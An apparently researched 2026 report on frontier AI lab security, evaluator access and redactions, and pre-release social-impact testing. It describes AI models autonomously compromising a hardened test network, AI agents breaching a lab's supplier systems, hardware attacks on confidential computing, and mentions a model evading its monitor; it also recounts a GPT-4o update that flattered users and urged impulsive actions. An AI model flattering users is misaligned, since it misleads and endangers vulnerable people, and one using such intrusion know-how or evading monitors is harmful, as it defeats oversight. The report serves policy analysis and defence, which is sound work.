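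A thief who controlled 100 such groups could steal the weights in 12 days by taking a different part from each, so the lab also has to monitor the total across all groups. The limit is harder to keep for a model that produces images or video. Every legitimate transfer of weights to another data centre needs an exception, so a lab that rents chips from several cloud companies has to make many.

Hardware protection keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chips that run the model, so an intruder who takes over the surrounding software still can't read them. The encryption can slow the model down, and the lab has to trust the chip maker's design. A lab that uses several makes of chip has to set up the protection for each one. New hardware takes so long to design and order that a lab should plan this protection for its next data centres rather than count on it for the next model.

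Two-person approval prevents anyone from copying weights or changing their protection alone. If researchers made 200 such requests a day and each took a second person ten minutes to check, the checks would occupy about four people full time. Researchers would probably lose more time waiting, and tired reviewers start to approve everything. AI agents make this worse because they can send requests faster than people can read them. A lab can approve routine types of job in advance and reserve human review for unusual ones.

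Work against insider threats includes background checks, records of who opened which files, and investigators who follow up on odd behavior. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. The salaries for this work are easier to budget for than its effects on staff. Heavy monitoring can drive away good researchers or make them resentful, and RAND counts disgruntled employees among the attackers that SL3 has to stop.

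Supplier checks delay purchases because a lab has to examine the companies that provide its chips, software and business tools. It then has to limit what each company can access. It may have to refuse a convenient product if the seller can't show how it protects its own systems. Small suppliers may not be able to afford the checks, which leaves the lab with fewer choices and higher prices.

Isolated training slows research the most. When a training cluster has no internet connection, engineers can't download missing software and agents can't look anything up online. Staff have to inspect copies of what they need before bringing them in. OpenAI's move to more secure environments in 2026 was costly and delayed its research. A lab can limit the disruption by putting only the systems that need the weights in small, closely guarded enclaves and doing other research on a less restricted network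 around them.

A lab that can't afford every security measure should begin by removing spare copies of the weights, cutting access and limiting outgoing data, because it can do this within months on its existing machines. At the same time, it needs to start planning secure facilities and hardware, or they won't be ready for the model after next.

### The 2026 test of a hardened network

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulations. The network was small and weakly defended, and the testers had deliberately left a way in. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

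The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with standard professional defences and no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models had compromised it without human help in every completed run (12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra). The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the imaginary company's research systems, and they did original security research to achieve it.

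*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. No completed run failed, so these figures don't leave out the cost of unsuccessful attempts.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, roughly as if an intruder had already broken in. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching. The testers had also turned off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest software updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which could make an attack either harder or easier, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute can't say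 from this test whether the models would escape detection on a real company's network.

The institute also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so members of the public can't expect the same help from the released model. But this is the right condition for judging the danger of stolen weights, because a thief would also run the model without the lab's safeguards. The head start is also less of a flaw than it seems, because a lab has to plan for an intruder who has already taken over an employee's computer, and for its own AI agents, which start inside its systems.

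These results make RAND's scale harder to apply. An amateur with the $1,000 budget RAND assumes could pay for almost six median runs, each of which did work that used to require skilled people. If models like these become available without safeguards, attackers with few people and little money could achieve what RAND expected only from larger groups. A lab that met SL3 against criminals in 2024 may no longer meet it once criminals have such a model. It should repeat its security tests with the strongest models it can use, including its own unreleased ones.

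Top state attackers probably still have abilities that the models lack. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than both, and the UK institute considers its own result a minimum, so a lab shouldn't rely on this gap for long.

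### Intruders and insiders at the labs

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through sales, personnel and IT software from outside companies (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral says the agents reached pay details, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

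Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of systems but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and not disclosing all of its tests, while Cathedral says it minimized its access to data.

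The intrusion is good evidence that Anthropic's suppliers were a weak point, but much weaker evidence that the weights were safe. If Cathedral deliberately limited what it touched, its agents may never have tried to reach the weights. A hostile attacker could also have used the stolen messages to learn which employees had access to the weights and then targeted those people.

An earlier lapse also involved an outside company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights, because the lab can cut off the users. But these users got in on the day of the model's limited release, which Anthropic meant to restrict to selected organisations.

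On October 9, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. OpenAI had found the device a week earlier. According to the Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had evidence that the engineer planned to place more. It had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

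If the accusation is true, OpenAI found the device within days, which suggests its detection is good. But limits on access to weights or on outgoing data would not have protected a conversation in that room. RAND's newer report covers this kind of loss. Besides protecting its computers, a lab needs physical searches and rules about where staff discuss sensitive methods.

### How to judge a security claim

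An outsider should first find out which attackers the lab claims to stop. A claim of "industry-leading security" only compares the lab with its rivals, all of which might be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. A claim to stop criminal groups and individual employees is more useful because someone can test it. The lab should also give a date, since attackers improve along with the models.

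The scope of security matters just as much. A lab may protect its newest weights well but leave older copies on a research cluster, or exclude a cloud company that runs the model for customers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers secure their whole development environment against threats from inside and outside. They would also describe their programmes publicly in general terms, give a government agency details on request and test their defences regularly. Limiting what is made public is sensible because a full description would help attackers. The public can then see what a lab claims, but has to rely on the agency or an independent tester to find out whether it is true.

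Here is the right kind of claim, from an imaginary lab. "Since March, a criminal group or a single employee could not have copied the weights of any model we trained this year, at our own sites or at our cloud suppliers. An outside company spent six weeks trying to copy them, starting from an ordinary employee's laptop. It reached one research system but no weights, and has since confirmed that we closed that route." A reader can see what the claim covers and what the testers did.

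Such penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, are the best evidence an outsider is likely to get. They are less informative if the rules bar testers from approaching staff, entering buildings or targeting suppliers, because this excludes many of the attacks on RAND's list. A useful test report also says whether the defenders knew about the test in advance and how long they took to notice it. Cathedral and Anthropic's dispute could have been smaller if they had agreed beforehand on the test's scope and on what each would publish.

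A break-in test can prove that a system has a weakness, but if the testers fail, they may simply have missed one. If six people fail after a month, that supports a claim about SL2 and perhaps SL3. It can't establish SL5, because no commercial test is close in scale to a billion-dollar operation by a thousand people.

Certifications are easier to obtain and show less. An ISO 27001 certificate means that an auditor found a working system for managing information security within a stated part of the company. In a SOC 2 audit, which is also common, the auditor examines the controls that the company has described. Both help business customers check that a lab takes ordinary care with data. But the audit may cover only the customer product and not the cluster that holds unreleased models, and neither kind of audit tests whether the lab could stop an attack by a state. Even government standards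 for secret data may not be enough. The *SL5 Control Catalog* starts with the rules that the US defence department applies to cloud services for secret information, then adds controls for frontier AI.

The size of a lab's security budget is, by itself, poor evidence of how secure the lab is. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment. An attacker needs only one unprotected route, and some routes are cheap. For example, RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. States can also reuse tools they have already developed, so another attack may cost them little.

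A security budget also covers things that have little to do with weights, such as guarding offices and preventing payment fraud, and it leaves out the research time lost to security rules. If new rules take half an hour from each ten-hour day of 1,000 researchers, the lab loses the equivalent of 50 people's work, but its security budget doesn't change. Another lab could spend twice as much on security products and appear more committed while letting hundreds of people copy the weights. An outsider learns more from how many people can copy the weights and how that number has changed since the last model.

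## Confidentiality of research, test results and customer data

A lab wants to keep its model weights from every outsider, but it has to show much of its other confidential information to somebody. Managers have to decide who may see each kind of information and when. Most of this information falls into four classes.

| Class of information | Example | Who should have access |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that would speed up rivals | A recipe for reinforcement learning | Staff who use the method, and outside evaluators whose conclusions depend on it |
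| Findings that would help attackers | A way past the misuse classifier | People who can fix the problem, and government security agencies |
| Customers' data | A company's prompts and documents | The customer, and a few reviewers when there are signs of misuse |
| Facts about risk | A model that evaded its monitor | The public |

### What secrecy costs

To protect its methods, a lab divides researchers into teams that can't read one another's work. Two teams may then run the same failed experiment, and safety researchers may not find out how their colleagues trained the model they are testing. The lab also has to record who opens which files and review papers before publication. If there are 300 papers and posts a year and each review takes two days, the lab needs nearly three full-time reviewers who are senior enough to recognize a sensitive detail.

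The larger loss from confidentiality is that other labs can't copy good safety methods. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers at AI companies read their rivals' papers and risk reports to learn how to handle alignment training and monitoring, but rarely find enough detail. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for them to share the details privately. A lab that cares about safety across the industry should therefore publish some safety methods even if they have commercial value.

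Findings that would help attackers often need to stay secret only for a while. Once engineers have repaired a classifier, or a software maker has patched a flaw that a model found, the lab can usually describe the problem, but instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous. While the secrecy lasts, the lab has to pay for vetted staff and isolated systems, and outside researchers can't repeat its tests. Another lab may have the same weakness without knowing it, so the lab should warn other affected developers before it tells the public.

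When a lab conceals facts about risk, other people bear most of the harm. Cotra points out that outside scientists could suffer if humanity lost control of AI but have much less to gain than company employees from faster progress. She expects the industry would balance safety and speed very differently if these scientists were involved. Disclosure is difficult because evidence of a risk often reveals a method too. For example, a chart of how fast a lab's models are improving may also show rivals which approach is working.

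### What labs publish

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report included many test scores but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and compute used to train it, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety but didn't say which reason applied to which detail. The amount of compute would interest a rival or a regulator much more than it would a criminal, so safety was a weak reason to withhold it. OpenAI also said it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on the value of openness.

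As of 2026, labs publish much more than they used to about what their models can do and how dangerous they might be. System cards include results from outside testers, and Anthropic issues risk reports with the sensitive parts removed. Labs still keep most of their training methods secret. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Such information includes much of what an outsider would need to check what share of its resources a lab spends on safety.

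Outside test results also depend on the lab's cooperation. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of access for its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that the public therefore needs more concrete evidence before audits can achieve much.

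### Customers' privacy and misuse monitoring

Labs offer some business customers zero data retention, which means the lab keeps no record of their prompts or the model's answers. This leaves no records at the lab for anyone to steal, leak or demand later. A hospital or law firm may be unable to use a model without this arrangement.

But a lab also uses its records of customer conversations to detect misuse. Without them, a classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back through an account after discovering a new kind of attack, or notice that someone has spread one dangerous project over 50 harmless-looking conversations. The lab also gets fewer real examples for training its classifiers.

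False alarms are also harder to handle without records of conversations. At the 1 percent false-positive rate of Anthropic's self-assessment check, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. Without records, the lab couldn't ask people to review the most urgent warnings, so it would have to block all 10,000 conversations automatically or ignore some of the warnings.

One compromise is to keep the classifier's results without the conversation text. The lab might know that an account triggered 12 cybersecurity warnings in a week, which is enough to suspend the account or question the customer, but nobody could check whether the warnings were correct. Another is to delete ordinary conversations at once and keep flagged ones for 30 days, although the customer then no longer has zero retention. A lab can reasonably offer zero retention for a model with modest abilities,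 but for one that can break into well-defended networks, it should keep flagged conversations or limit access to vetted customers.

Customers also have to trust the lab to delete their data as promised. Confidential computing is meant to reduce that need for trust by encrypting a server's memory while the server processes the data, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, the customer's software requests remote attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what software the server is running. A misuse classifier can run inside the protected area and report only its verdict.

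In 2026 researchers found flaws in both the encryption and the attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that uses a small circuit board costing less than $200. An attacker who already controls the server's software inserts the board between the processor and a memory module, where it silently discards new data. The processor then reads old encrypted data as if it were current, because these systems don't check that data is up to date. On Intel's system, the researchers read a customer's protected memory. They also altered the record that attestation relies on, so a machine under an attacker's control could pass as a trusted one.

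The attestation flaw lies in how a customer's connection is tied to the server the customer has checked. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker can let the customer verify a genuine server and then divert the data to a compromised one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the connection to the server, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects real services, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

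Confidential computing helps protect data from ordinary employees and many remote intruders, who can't easily open a server. It offers much less protection against the company that runs the data center, which has physical access and controls the software. A customer who wants privacy from that company still needs a contract, access records and outside inspections.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

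METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published it on November 5, 2026, after eleven weeks of work that ended on October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

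METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

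Other ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher told METR people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. In informal polls, staff said on average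 that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a company can't improve its models 12 times faster just because each person writes code more quickly.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had relied on most heavily, saying these confidential details could help other developers move faster. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It did so at the top of the assessment and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

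Readers can therefore examine the benchmark analysis, but its range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to support a firm conclusion. They can't examine the evidence about bottlenecks, which matters more for judging what will happen next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. This is possible, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

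METR was also going to check how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. So METR didn't verify the company's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its R&D compute. For anyone judging the share of compute that goes to safety, this is a greater loss than the redactions, because METR saw the redacted evidence.

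### The dispute over the redactions

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made it harder to check METR's work. He defended them, saying that the details had commercial value and could help rivals speed up their own research. A leak that helps rivals catch up could also harm safety by leaving every lab with less time for safety work. The right to redact probably also made Anthropic more willing to give METR access. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment couldn't have happened without them.

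But a company that controls the redactions can also hide bad news, and Anthropic's August risk report gives some reason to worry. Brinsa compares the report's public and private versions. In the public one, Anthropic described a large speedup from AI that had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. In the private one, it put its central estimate just under 2 and added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. Still, it left out the uncertainty, from which rivals could have learned nothing about how to train a model.

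The omission mattered because the acceleration was relevant to one of Anthropic's warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then. Readers of the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

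The argument about rivals is also weaker when the evidence would go to a public body in confidence. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted assessment. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne is right that a good reason to withhold something from publication may not justify withholding it from a committee. Each extra copy might leak, but Anthropic could let a few members read the document under supervision without taking a copy.

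### Terms for withholding evidence

A lab and an evaluator should agree on confidentiality terms before the work starts, when neither knows whether the results will be embarrassing. The evaluator should at least be free to disclose that the lab withheld evidence, what kind it was and whether the conclusions depend on it. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes otherwise.

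Such a statement means less if the lab can stop the whole publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. This is reassuring about that review, but the public might never hear of one that a lab had blocked. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis from METR's newer work inside the company.

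A second party should see the withheld evidence and judge whether the lab had good reason to withhold it. METR (2026) did part of this when it read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its review. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February 2026 report, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. Without that assessment, readers know that an evaluator agrees with the conclusion but not whether the secrecy was necessary.

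Ideally, someone other than the evaluator would judge the redactions. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A government institute, or a second evaluator with no prospect of future work at the lab, would find it easier to object.

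Evaluators also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material on the lab's own machines.

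Finally, the lab should set a date for publishing what it withheld. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now progresses about twice as fast as before, so a year-old method would probably help a rival less than it would have in 2024. The delay also makes the evidence less useful to the public, so the lab shouldn't delay publishing the conclusions about risk. A one-year delay might apply to METR's assessment as follows.

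| Evidence | Publish at once | Publish after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | A range for the overall rate | How much each type of method contributed |
| Bottlenecks | Whether any is likely to slow progress within a year | What they are and how staff get around them |
| Forecasts | Whether the next model may cross a safety threshold | The forecasts themselves, next to what happened |

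Publication should be automatic when the delay ends unless the second party agrees to an extension, because a lab that could extend the delay alone might never publish. Instructions that would help someone build a weapon need a permanent exception, and the second party should confirm that the lab uses the exception only for such instructions.

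## Measuring and reducing effects on society before release

A model can hurt people in ordinary use, even when nobody has stolen it or attacked its safeguards. A lonely user may come to depend on a chatbot, or an employer may stop hiring junior staff. Social impact work measures such effects and tries to reduce them. It needs few chips but a lot of time from clinicians, economists and volunteers, and some of it can't begin until the public is using the model.

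### What a lab can learn before release

To test for harm to vulnerable users, a lab writes conversations in which a fictional user shows signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions or mania. Clinicians grade the model's replies, or another model grades them using a guide the clinicians wrote. Tests for emotional reliance work the same way, but the graders look for replies that encourage the user to prefer the chatbot to other people.

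OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for such tests. Running 1,000 conversations of 50,000 tokens each would cost at most $250 at RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs. Expert review costs more. OpenAI had help from over 170 clinicians, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the model's responses. If three experts spent ten minutes on each response at $200 an hour, this would cost $180,000. A lab shouldn't save money by using one grader per response, because OpenAI's experts agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

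A bias test sends the model pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as the name on a job application, and compares the answers. In a persuasion test, volunteers state their opinion on an issue before and after discussing it with the model, while a control group talks to the model about something else. The effect is the difference between the two groups' changes in opinion. A lab can finish both tests before release, but one conversation may reveal little about how the model affects someone who trusts it and uses it for months.

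Effects on jobs are harder to predict. A lab can test whether a model performs tasks from many occupations, but not whether employers will then hire fewer people. Its own staff provide an early hint because they use new models first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One employee regretted that asking Claude for help had replaced the small favors colleagues used to do for each other. However, the experience of engineers at a rich AI company is a poor guide to what will happen to call centre workers.

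| Effect | What a lab can do before release | What it can learn only from use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable users | Grade replies to difficult conversations | How many people are in distress and what happens to them |
| Emotional reliance | Run trials of a few weeks with volunteers | Who withdraws from other people over a year |
| Bias | Compare answers to paired requests | How customers use the answers in real decisions |
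| Persuasion | Run experiments with a control group | The effect of repeated conversations and organized campaigns |
| Jobs | Test work tasks and study its own staff | Changes in hiring, pay and hours |
| Attacks on software | Give defenders early access | Whether software owners install the fixes |

A lab should also get advice on which harms to test for from people the product may affect, such as parents, teachers and people who have been through a mental health crisis. It has to do this early, because a consultation in the final week can't change the tests. Clinicians are a good source of advice, but they see only people who seek treatment.

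### Why some of the money has to wait

Severe harms are rare among users, so small trials miss them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 percent showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

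*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes an earlier month-long study of emotional well-being that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this doesn't establish whether heavy use caused them. A month-long study would fit in the 12 weeks between a nearly final model and its release. But at OpenAI's estimated rate, fewer than one of the 981 participants would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

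If a new model raised that rate by a quarter, a lab would need to compare about 400,000 users of the new model with as many users of the old one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase in a week. A trial that large would already be a partial release, and the estimate unrealistically assumes that the lab can recognize every case.

Observing a model in use also shows how far an improvement in test scores carries over to real conversations. OpenAI measured its October 2025 update to GPT-5 in three ways. The table gives the reduction in undesired responses. The first column is calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

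| Subject | Automated tests, compared with the earlier GPT-5 | Live conversations, compared with the earlier GPT-5 | Experts' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The experts compared the update with a different model, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, for two of the three subjects, the automated tests suggest a larger improvement than the live conversations do. None of these figures measures whether users were better off. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.1 system card that tests before release focus on near-worst cases, while live measurements show how common a risk is and how users' behavior changes.

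A lab therefore has to reserve money for after launch. Having experts review 2,000 conversations a week at ten minutes each would take about nine full-time people and cost $3.5 million a year at the same $200 an hour, about 19 times the cost of the expert ratings before release. The lab also needs a way to study customers whose conversations it doesn't keep, perhaps through volunteers who share theirs.

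### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, too eager to please. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer, for example for correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

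Before release, the model did well in most automated tests, including tests of its behavior. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release checks. Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good test results, and they released the model.

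OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly, so it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a less favorable version, based on the newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI said its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel to discuss it. Users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version. If this version is right, one of OpenAI's teams recognized the fault but couldn't stop the release.

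Restoring the earlier version didn't fully solve the problem either. It dated from March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, counted it among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Testing for sycophancy was already possible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment. In October, six months after the faulty update, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. It confirmed in its material on GPT-5.1 that these had become part of the review before release.

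By April, OpenAI had already paid for the research and the testers, but nobody had turned the research into a release test, and more chips would hardly have helped. A lab should therefore give each project on social harm a few weeks of engineering time to turn its research into a release test, and reserve at least a week before launch to investigate testers' objections.

The case also supports paying for monitoring after launch. OpenAI noticed the fault within days, when users were complaining, but people who welcomed the flattery had no reason to complain. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation at the time, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

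### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and its complaint cites OpenAI's own statement about the GPT-4o update, according to PPC Land. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Accounts of the case so far report no court findings that support these allegations.

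Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of testing its models too little and using sycophancy to make users dependent. The states say the company's pledge of compute for safety research, which they allege it didn't fulfill, contributed to a false appearance of safety. Some of them want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate alignment with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

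Texas also sued in October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. Oregon followed on November 17, seeking at least $2.035 billion in damages. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state alleges that teenagers can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls. Oregon's attorney general said no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit.

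OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more, but acknowledged that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and mostly use it for learning or practical tasks (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). These figures describe typical use, but an average can hide a small group of very heavy users, who had the worst outcomes in OpenAI's own study.

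Lawsuits give a lab a financial reason to prevent harms that would otherwise cost it little. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social networks. But a lab that budgets only to avoid losing lawsuits may spend the money on warnings and consent forms instead of better tests.

### What labs fund outside the company

Labs also pay outsiders to study or reduce social effects. Anthropic's Economic Futures Program, which began in 2025, offered researchers grants of up to $50,000 to study AI's effects on work. Such a grant can pay for a survey or an analysis of existing data, but following thousands of workers for several years would cost far more. Economists may find the lab's data more useful than its money, because only the lab can see which tasks customers give its models.

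Staged access for defenders means letting people who protect important software use a model before the public can. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it promised up to $100 million in credits for using Claude Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In the first weeks, the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reported that fixing them had become the bottleneck. If software owners fixed 100 a week, 10,000 would take almost two years. A lab that funds only the search for flaws may leave defenders with too few people to fix them.

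The $100 million is a maximum, based on the credits' sale price rather than the cost of the compute. To show what it has spent, the company would need to report how many credits defenders used and how many flaws they fixed.

Labs can also let defenders use a released model for some security work. Anthropic allows Claude Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code at all access levels, but blocks it from searching compiled programs for them, a method attackers use more often. This requires few extra resources and helps small organizations that would never get early access.

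The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, has made the largest promise. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to technical work on making society more resilient to AI. The announcement gave no timetable, so the figure should not be read as annual spending. A separate $50 million fund for community groups had awarded $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits by December 2025. Outsiders can check awards like these with the recipients.

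Critics doubt that the Foundation's money is secure. A coalition of more than 50 organizations argues in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) that California's agreement to OpenAI's restructuring didn't adequately protect OpenAI's charitable mission or assets. Even if the Foundation pays in full, medical research grants won't make the next chatbot safer for a teenager in distress.

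### Why this work is easy to cut

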